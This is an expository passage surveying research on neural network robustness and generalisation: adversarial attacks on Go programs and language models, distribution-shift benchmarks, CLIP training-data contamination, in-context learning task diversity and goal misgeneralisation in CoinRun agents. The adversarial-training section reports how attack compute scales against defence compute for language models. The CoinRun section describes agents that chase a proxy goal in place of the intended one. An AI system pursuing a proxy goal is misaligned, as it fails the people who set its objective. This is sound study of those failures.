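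Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against it while using no more search than it does. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because a second copy would win half the time. The true minimum is impossible to calculate, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on robustness, equal to the computation used to train the attacker.

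A failed attack is harder to interpret. The original opponent made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The new opponent that won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits might also have found such a strategy with more training, or it might never have improved.

### Attack and defence in language models

Developers also train language models to resist inputs written to make them fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this works as models grow and as attackers and defenders use more computation. It tested models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights, mostly on tasks with a clear right answer, such as recognising spam.

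Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. To reach a given level of protection, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation.

Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one they had not seen. Training against a very weak attack helped less against a strong one, particularly for larger models. When Howe and colleagues changed the form of the training attack slightly, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained more slowly or stopped improving. With a bigger change, no model was reliably protected. As with image distortions, the benefit shrank as the tests became less like the training examples,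 although larger models generalised somewhat further.

To compare attack with defence, they measured how much computation an attacker needed for a success rate of 2 per cent as the defender did more adversarial training. Roughly,

attack computation needed ∝ (defence computation)^s

and s was below 1 for every size of model in this comparison. If s were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much defence would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. The exponent was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. In this sense, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

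The total compute an attack needs depends on the starting level as well as the exponent, so an exponent below 1 does not mean that attacking takes less compute than defending. For larger models, attackers needed more compute relative to what the defender had used. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and their models were small by 2026 standards. They also tested adversarial training by itself, whereas companies usually combine several defences.

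Extra computation when a model answers may also help. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others suggesting that it can reliably make language models more robust. Deeper search had a similar effect in Go, but KataGo's June 2022 network still lost most of its games at ten million visits.

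## Do web-scale datasets generalise better, or do they contain the test cases?

Networks more often face ordinary changes in their inputs, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or an app gains users in another country, than opponents as persistent as the ones that beat KataGo. Many developers now prepare for these changes by training on enormous collections from the web, and the resulting networks do far better than older ones on the standard tests with unfamiliar pictures. They may have learned something more general. But the web is so large that the training data may include thousands of pictures like the ones in the tests, and the tests would then no longer measure how the networks handle unfamiliar pictures.

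### How the tests work

A distribution-shift benchmark has two test sets for the same task, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. Researchers have collected several alternative test sets for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains the paintings, toys and embroidery on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeepAugment.

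Another set, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. It is hard mainly for networks no better than that one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that weaker networks scored close to chance on it, while for stronger ones each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. Engineers who log their own system's errors build a similar collection.

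WILDS is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practical uses. In its satellite task, networks train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The wildlife task tests networks on photos from automatic cameras in places absent from the training data. A third task tests them on microscope slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data.

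DomainBed, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, comes closest to testing a held-out kind of input. A network trains on pictures in several styles, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, then classifies pictures in a style left out of training. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training on the pooled pictures did at least as well as the eight algorithms in the comparison that were designed for this task. But DomainBed compares algorithms on fixed data, so it does not show how much adding another style of picture would help.

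### Effective robustness

To measure effective robustness, Taori and colleagues take a network's accuracy under shift and subtract the score that its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

To find β, they plotted the two scores of 78 standard ImageNet networks against each other and fitted a straight line. Both axes are stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent, which halves the errors, covers more distance than a rise from 50 to 51.

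Suppose a network scores 80 per cent on the ordinary test and 70 per cent under the shift, as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Its developers retrain it with a new method, and it now scores 70 per cent on the ordinary test and 63 per cent under the shift. The line predicts 58 per cent under the shift for a network with that ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness has risen to 5 points. But the network's accuracy under the shift has fallen by 7 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy under the shift relative robustness, and they count a method as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive. Adversarially trained networks had the same problem on a test that takes a network's worst answer across neighbouring video frames. On average, they scored 6.7 points above the line but 8.5 points below comparable networks without that training.

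Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 86 of which used some method meant to make them robust. On shifts between collections of real photographs, most of these methods left networks about as accurate as their standard test accuracy predicted. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond that prediction, correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness to artificial corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment did better on renditions, where a network trained with both was 11 percentage points more accurate than predicted.

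Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several real shifts, but it helped unevenly. One network trained on 300 million images from a private Google dataset lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another network trained on the same dataset fell slightly below the line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines in many other tasks, including the satellite and wildlife tasks from WILDS. Very different models fell on the same line, even simple ones that label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. So did networks trained on random samples of 1 to 80 per cent of the data. More data of the same kind improved both scores without changing the relation between them. The tissue slides were an exception, as networks that scored 95 per cent at familiar hospitals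 scored anywhere from 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines are common. Two classes of input are round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. In use, the clouds move closer together or spread out, and they also drift in a random direction. Each accuracy corresponds to a number z, the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary in standard deviations. Then, with high probability,

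z under shift ≈ (α / γ) × ordinary z

where α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes and γ is the factor by which they spread. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7 per cent accuracy (z = 2) falls to 91.9 per cent (z = 1.4), and one with 84.1 per cent (z = 1) falls to 75.8. The drift has almost no effect because, with so many dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to line up with the one the classifier uses.

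This argument assumes that the classifier's training had nothing to do with the direction of the drift. Extra training data that contains information about the drift can therefore lift a classifier above the line. This may have happened in the wildlife task, where networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on wildlife pictures. In the satellite task, the same pretraining moved networks along the old line. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn from ImageNet to handle many camera angles. This helps when the cameras in a forest change, but satellite pictures are always taken from above.

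### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet. Its accuracy was well above the line on many shifts. Most ImageNet networks lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6.

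CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which difference explained its robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. Then they trained one network on these captions and another on the usual class labels, using the same pictures. The network trained on captions still fell on the ImageNet line.

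They also tried the reverse. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without the captions, then gave it class labels, which they got by searching the captions for class names. This network matched one trained in CLIP's way on the same pictures, although it used no language model. The size of the collection could not be the cause either, because networks trained on random subsets of a dataset fall on the same line, so the remaining explanation was the mix of pictures. Captions help indirectly, by letting developers use a varied collection that nobody has labelled.

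The networks trained on captioned ImageNet pictures reached at most 31.5 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, which is poor by CLIP's standards, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. But a later comparison is consistent with the view that the training data is the cause. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested 83 CLIP models and 127 other networks on photographs sorted by what is unusual about them. The CLIP models were more robust on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and size, but less robust when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly in view. CLIP models trained on LAION, an open web collection, did better with unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but worse with unusual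 poses and backgrounds. Enlarging the LAION sample from 80 million to 2 billion pictures did not change this pattern.

Fang and colleagues describe the web collection as more diverse. Training on many kinds of photograph may have taught CLIP features that also work for drawings, or the collection may have included drawings.

### Removing the most similar pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing pictures from the training data and retraining. To measure how alike two pictures are, they used a trained CLIP model to turn each into a list of numbers, then took the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Pictures with a high cosine tend to share both subject and style.

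CLIP classified test sketches more accurately when its training data contained similar pictures. It got 35 per cent right when the closest training picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69 per cent when the training data contained a near copy. About 3 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near copies in LAION, while 0.04 per cent had near copies in ImageNet.

A fair comparison required a web dataset no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web picture that was closer to the test picture than that one. Doing this for six test sets together removed about 12 million pictures.

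| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.1% |

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted only the training pictures closest to ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches was 44.8 per cent. The ImageNet line predicts about 14 per cent for a network with the same ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness was about 31 points, down from about 36 before the deletions. Close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and the researchers concluded that the size and variety of the data had led CLIP to learn more general features.

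They also pointed out a gap in the experiment. For a test sketch of a dog, they deleted the most similar web sketches but left plenty of sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP might have learned what dogs look like from photographs and how sketches work from the other sketches. In Marcus's terms, a sketched dog would then lie inside the training space, like a camel on grass.

### Removing the drawings

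A year later, several of the same researchers removed the whole style (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They define a rendition as a picture with flat or simplified texture, such as a drawing, a painting or clip art. They sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers on most of them. They set the classifiers to 98 per cent precision and left out doubtful pictures, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

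The sorters also showed that the 2023 experiment had left most of the renditions in the collection. They made up at least 6.4 per cent of the pictures after its deletions, compared with at least 7.9 per cent before.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, because the rendition tests contained some photographs and the photograph tests contained some renditions.

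| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The accuracy of the photographs-only models relative to models trained on random samples stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that a CLIP model trained on one style generalises to the other about as badly as older ImageNet networks did. They present this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion.

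Training on photographs helped a little. A model that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it had learned carried over. But adding a few renditions to the training data raised that accuracy more than adding a great many photographs.

On the tests made of photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), the photographs-only models had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Web photographs evidently prepare a network for odd angles and backgrounds better than ImageNet does. This could be real generalisation, but nobody removed photographs of objects at odd angles from the web data before training, so the models may have trained on images similar to the test cases. Removing them would be hard, because an unusual angle is much harder to define than a drawing.

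Both sets of results make sense if CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar style but does poorly when the style is new. Deleting the closest sketches removed some combinations but left other examples of each object and of the style, whereas deleting all the renditions removed the style itself. The experiments do not prove that CLIP works this way, because the 2023 deletions probably also left some sketches of dogs.

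### Distortions that the web does not contain

Web-scale data has also undermined ImageNet-C, with its 15 artificial corruptions. Li and colleagues searched LAION for words related to those corruptions and easily found pictures with the same noise, blur, snow and compression faults. For their own test, LAION-C, they invented six distortions that should be very rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour.
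- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other pictures.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five strengths, and the viewer chooses among 16 kinds of object, so guessing scores about 6 per cent. On a common measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, seeing each picture for two and a half seconds.

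| Viewer | All six distortions | Mosaic | Glitched | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (EVA) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

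The best of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, already beat every person overall, whereas people mostly won in the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. The results count against the view that web-trained networks can handle only what they were trained on. They are also hard to explain by absorption alone, since hardly anyone puts mosaics of this kind online.

It is less clear how much the data contributed, because the best models were also larger and differently designed. Among networks pretrained on LAION, a large one scored 57 per cent and a much smaller one only 36, so web-scale data was not enough by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that some models did well on the shape and sticker distortions because they had trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures. If so, training had already taught these models part of the skill needed for the new distortions, as with AugMix and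 motion blur.

The models probably do not recognise objects the way people do. They made different mistakes, and on heavily covered pictures some seem to have inferred the object from the little background still visible. At the strongest setting, the stickers hide about 92 per cent of the object, so a good score there may depend on the background.

Li and colleagues also trained one network on the six distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 per cent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 per cent on vertical lines, which shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. They did not train on five distortions and test on the sixth, so the experiment does not show whether training on some distortions helps with others.

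### New users and new tables

Language models' inputs shift when people's requests change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied about 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public record of people using OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Their method, LENS, divides the prompts by date, place and type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote). For each comparison, they trained two copies of a small open model, one on prompts from the same group as the test prompts and the other on prompts from a different group or, for dates, only on earlier prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered the test prompts better.

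The table shows how often the copy trained on the other prompts lost, won or tied. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and two random samples of prompts score 0.96.

| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that the ability to follow instructions transfers poorly to new users. The losses do not measure a fall in accuracy, because a loss means only that the judge preferred the other answer, even slightly. The two copies were close for dates. The losses also do not follow the measured similarity of the prompts, since the types of user had the most similar prompts and the copies still lost 87 per cent of the time.

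The winning copy probably won because it had trained on near-duplicates of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users resend the same template with small changes. In their examples from single places, a few people seem to have written many of the prompts. Two of the Pennsylvania examples ask for scripts about college sport, and prompts from Massachusetts ask for vividly detailed stories. If that is typical, LENS mostly measures how much it helps to have the test cases in the training data. LENS also includes no copy without the extra training, so it cannot show whether learning from other people's prompts helped at all. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, though the largest lost about as often as the smaller ones.

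Researchers have recently asked the same question about tables of data. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. Given a new table with the answers filled in for some rows, it predicts the rest without changing its weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three shifts: predicting who votes in the American South from data on other regions, predicting high blood lead in children across levels of household poverty, and predicting loan repayment where the share of people who repay had changed.

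The score was the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. All nine models did worse under shift. The models that the study classes as pretrained on real tables had a median score of about 0.78 under shift, against 0.77 for those pretrained on artificial tables. But their scores fell further from the ordinary test, by an average of 0.019 against 0.012. Models with better ordinary scores tended to have better shifted scores, and none consistently departed from this trend, much as Miller and colleagues had found for images.

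The comparison between real and artificial data is weak. The differences are small, two models were too demanding to run on the voting data, and the study puts TabFM in the real-data group while describing it as trained on artificial tables. Better pretraining raised scores under shift by raising scores in general, and this broader result does not depend on how the models are grouped.

### What benchmark gains show about a fix

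If the aim is fewer failures in use, it hardly matters whether a network generalised to drawings or trained on them. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million pictures in a photographs-only training set with renditions, the resulting model scored 0.75 points lower on photographs and 23 points higher on renditions. At face value, the replacement reduces failures overall if renditions make up more than 0.75 / (0.75 + 23), or about 3 per cent, of what users submit. A benchmark gain is good evidence of fewer failures if the benchmark resembles the intended use, even when the training data contains similar pictures. Near copies of the test pictures would still inflate the score.

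The same gain may be worth very little for reliability in unforeseen situations. Effective robustness does not settle the matter, because it compares a network with a trend line from networks trained on ImageNet, and a network can rise above that line either by learning a more general rule or by training on the shifted inputs. CLIP's 31-point gain on sketches looked like the result of a more general rule, but removing drawings from the training data suggested that it came from training on similar images.

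Researchers have two ways to keep test cases out of the training data, and both have drawbacks. They can remove one kind of input and retrain the model from scratch, which requires a reliable way to recognise those inputs and enough computing power. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this with 57 million pictures, a small fraction of what leading models now use. Researchers can also create inputs that the web does not yet contain, as Li and colleagues did with sticker-covered pictures, but success on these may do little to predict the failures people actually encounter.

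If a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can only test its model on invented inputs, and these do not stay new. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images are public, so later web collections may include them.

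## When varied examples lead a network to the general rule

With web-scale data, it is hard to tell whether a network has learned a general rule or trained on similar cases, but small experiments can distinguish the two. If researchers generate every example from a rule they know, they can calculate what a network would output if it had memorised its training cases or if it had learned the rule, and compare both with its actual output.

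### Memorising tasks or solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict numbers from examples. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The network receives a sequence of up to 16 pairs, each made of eight random numbers x and a target y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus some noise. It has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The network's parameters stay fixed during the sequence, so it must infer w from the pairs, which is called in-context learning.

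The training data contained M different tasks, with fresh random numbers each time a task came up. A network that had memorised the M lists of weights could average them, favouring those that fit the pairs so far:

estimate of w = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the pairs) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks, but this one fails on tasks outside the list. The general method is ridge regression, which fits weights to the pairs directly while keeping them small:

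estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs and y the targets. It works for any list of weights.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions matched the memorising method, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences from the same tasks reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below that threshold, the extra sequences brought the network closer to the memorising method and made it worse at new tasks. Above it, they brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss.

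Coverage cannot explain this, because the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights per task, yet the threshold only roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues raised that number, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at every size, while the memorising method fell further behind as the number of weights grew. This is clear evidence that the network found the general rule, at least for a rule this simple.

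A smaller transformer switched to the general rule somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside a two-layer transformer to find what sets such thresholds. Each task was a ten-state Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. The network could identify which training chain had produced a sequence and use its memorized probabilities, or it could count what had followed each state earlier in that sequence. Different circuits carried out the two methods.

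They found two thresholds in the number of chains. The counting circuit takes about the same amount of training to form however many chains there are, and below the first threshold the network memorises the chains before that circuit forms. Above the second, the network lacks the capacity to store any of the chains reliably, so it keeps counting indefinitely. Between the two, it learns the general method, counting, and later replaces it with memorisation. The counting phase lasts longer as the number of chains approaches the second threshold, and halving the remaining distance makes it about four times as long.

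*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the same fading in three other kinds of task, including regression. So a network that passes a test on new tasks may fail that test after more training on the same data.

### Training on one part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so no region of the task space was missing from training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) deliberately left out a region. The tasks can be pictured as points on a globe, where the direction from the centre to each point gives that task's weights. All the training tasks lie within some angle of the north pole. At 30 degrees they fill a cap around the Arctic, at 90 degrees they fill the northern hemisphere, and at 120 degrees they reach a third of the way from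 the equator to the south pole. The experiment used ten weights, so the full version of this globe has ten dimensions. The researchers tested each network on narrow rings of tasks all the way down to the south pole, where the right weights are the reverse of those at the north pole.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, the error was low everywhere, including within five degrees of the south pole. The threshold was about 135 degrees when the targets were noisy or when the network had to give a yes-or-no answer instead of a number.

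A method that made the best possible use of the training distribution would assume that every task lay inside the cap, so for a task at the south pole it could at best return the nearest task on the cap's edge. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already did better than that on the far side.

The switch came at about 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, although a cap of that size covers 75 per cent of the surface in three dimensions and about 94 per cent in ten. The high coverage in ten dimensions makes the result there seem less impressive, but the share of the surface covered does not seem to determine when the switch happens. Networks with two, three and ten layers also switched at the same angle. Goddard and colleagues have no theory that predicts this angle.

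They also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the network failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, it solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. It solved both only when trained on many tasks spread over a large cap. Testing only on new tasks inside the cap would not distinguish the last two outcomes.

When the sequence contained only a few pairs, the specialised networks, trained on small caps, beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks inside the cap. The general rule may therefore be the worse choice for a system that will only be used on a narrow range of tasks.

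### Copying by position or by content

The regression experiments show that variety can change what a network learns. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved how this happens in a simpler task. The network reads a sequence of filler words, a trigger word, an answer word, more filler and then the trigger again, and has to output the answer word. The general solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the word after it. Language models use circuits that do this, called induction heads, to continue patterns in text.

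In the training data, the two stretches of filler always had the same length, ℓ. This put the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, the middle of the sequence. With three filler words in each stretch, the second trigger is word 9 and the answer is word 5. A network can get every training sequence right by copying the middle word without looking for the trigger. Such a network fails when the two stretches have different lengths.

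This positional shortcut stays perfectly accurate however many lengths the training data includes, but varied lengths weaken what the network learns about position. Each training sequence strengthens a link from the position of the second trigger to the middle position, and another from the trigger word to whatever followed it earlier. The link between positions is different for every length, so varied lengths divide the training signal among many such links, while all the sequences strengthen the same link from the trigger word.

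Kawata and colleagues compare the two with what they call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, then

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths)

The numerator is the strength of the strongest positional link, and the denominator is the strength of the link from the trigger word. The division by ℓ reflects that an untrained network spreads its attention evenly, so each word in a long sequence gets less. The table gives the ratio when all the lengths in a range are equally common.

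| Filler lengths in training | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

Training produces the general circuit if the ratio is below a threshold. Above a second, somewhat higher threshold, the network fails on some sequences with unequal stretches. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger words. More trigger words make the general circuit harder to learn because each word gets a smaller share of the training.

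Training on six long lengths works almost as well as training on thirteen lengths that include short ones, but longer sequences take more computation. If the ratio must be at most 1/N, the mix that needs the least computation uses lengths 1 to N, with length 2 twice as common as length 1, length 3 three times as common as length 1, and so on. Spreading the examples evenly would therefore waste computation, even in a task this simple.

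The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained in two large steps, with the previous word already built into each input. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. More varied lengths again led the model to copy by content, though the change was more gradual than in the theory.

### Directions that training never combined

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, gave conditions under which a network can solve regression tasks that had zero probability in training. Suppose each task is an arrow on a sheet of paper. Half of the training arrows point east or west and half point north or south, so none point north-east. Kwon and colleagues proved that the best network of a certain simple type still solves north-east tasks, and every other task on the sheet, as long as it receives enough input-output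 pairs.

The network in the proof is a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism. Its prediction has the form

prediction = xᵀAc, where c is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the pairs

and A is a grid of numbers fixed by training. With many pairs, c comes close to the hidden weights w. Training on east and north tasks leads to an A that returns both kinds of arrow unchanged. A north-east arrow is the sum of an east arrow and a north arrow, and multiplying a sum by A gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding. The network therefore gets north-east right without further training.

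Training gives A no reason to keep any part of a task that points up off the paper, so the network loses that part. If the training directions span q dimensions and the new tasks tilt out of them by an angle θ, the average squared error is

q sin²θ + σ²

At 30 degrees, the network's error, excluding noise, is a quarter of the error from always answering zero. At 90 degrees, the network does no better than always answering zero.

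Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2, which has ordinary attention. After they trained GPT-2 on three kinds of curve separately, it also predicted mixtures of the three. When trained on only one kind, it did worse the further the test curves were from that kind. Goddard and colleagues cite another group's experiment in which transformers failed on regression tasks at right angles to all the training tasks, as the formula predicts.

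Kwon and colleagues suggest that apparent successes outside the training distribution happen because the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. Lying within the span may be necessary, but the sphere experiments suggest it is not enough. The arrows in even a small cap around the north pole can be added and subtracted in the right amounts to produce any direction, yet networks trained on small caps failed outside them. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues' training tasks came in opposite pairs, while a small cap never contains both a task and its reverse. Their proof also concerns the best possible network of its type, which training may not find.

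### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn a shortcut in place of its intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. The 100,000 training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still dodged obstacles skilfully, so they had kept their abilities while pursuing the wrong goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

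Researchers checked what the agent had learned by making the wall at the end passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

A success rate alone can hide this failure, because a character that runs right will often touch the coin on the way. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

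Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped further. The agent had not learned to go for the coin from a hundred thousand varied levels because the coin was at the end of every one. A small share of levels with a moved coin may be enough because a coin is easy to recognise. Jha and colleagues similarly found that very few counterexamples were needed when the intended rule was easy to extract.

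However, these added levels were the same kind as the test levels, so the experiment does not show that the repair generalises. A replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, comes closer to showing this. Training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level taught their agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

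In another maze, the target was always a yellow line during training, and in the test the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases that counted. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines had both led to the target in training. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, they needed to train it on lines of other colours too.

### New combinations of colour and shape

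Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how networks handle new combinations of familiar visual features, such as colour and shape. They trained a network to name both features in pictures of some combinations, then tested it on the others.

Each feature had three values, and each value appeared in two combinations, so training covered six of the nine possible combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by around 78 points, to below the one in three expected from guessing. The network probably used one feature to rule out values of the other. If red digits in training are always 1s or 2s, "red" is good evidence against a 3, and the network then gets every red 3 wrong. In each image dataset, though, accuracy on at least one feature fell much less,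 by between 3 and 17 per cent.

Uselis and colleagues also tried adding more pictures of the same combinations. Even with four times as many, accuracy on the missing combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on the familiar ones. The test was extreme, though, which weakens it as evidence against collecting more data. Each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a square and every square is red, for example, a network can't tell from the pictures which feature is the colour, and by Zhao's argument it couldn't tell from any number of such pictures.

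Adding new combinations did help. The table gives the rough pattern across several collections.

| Combinations used in training | Accuracy on missing combinations | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance | Features hard to read out |
| 25–75% | 60–80% | Features readable, but not neatly separated |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most collections | Close to one part for colour plus one for shape |

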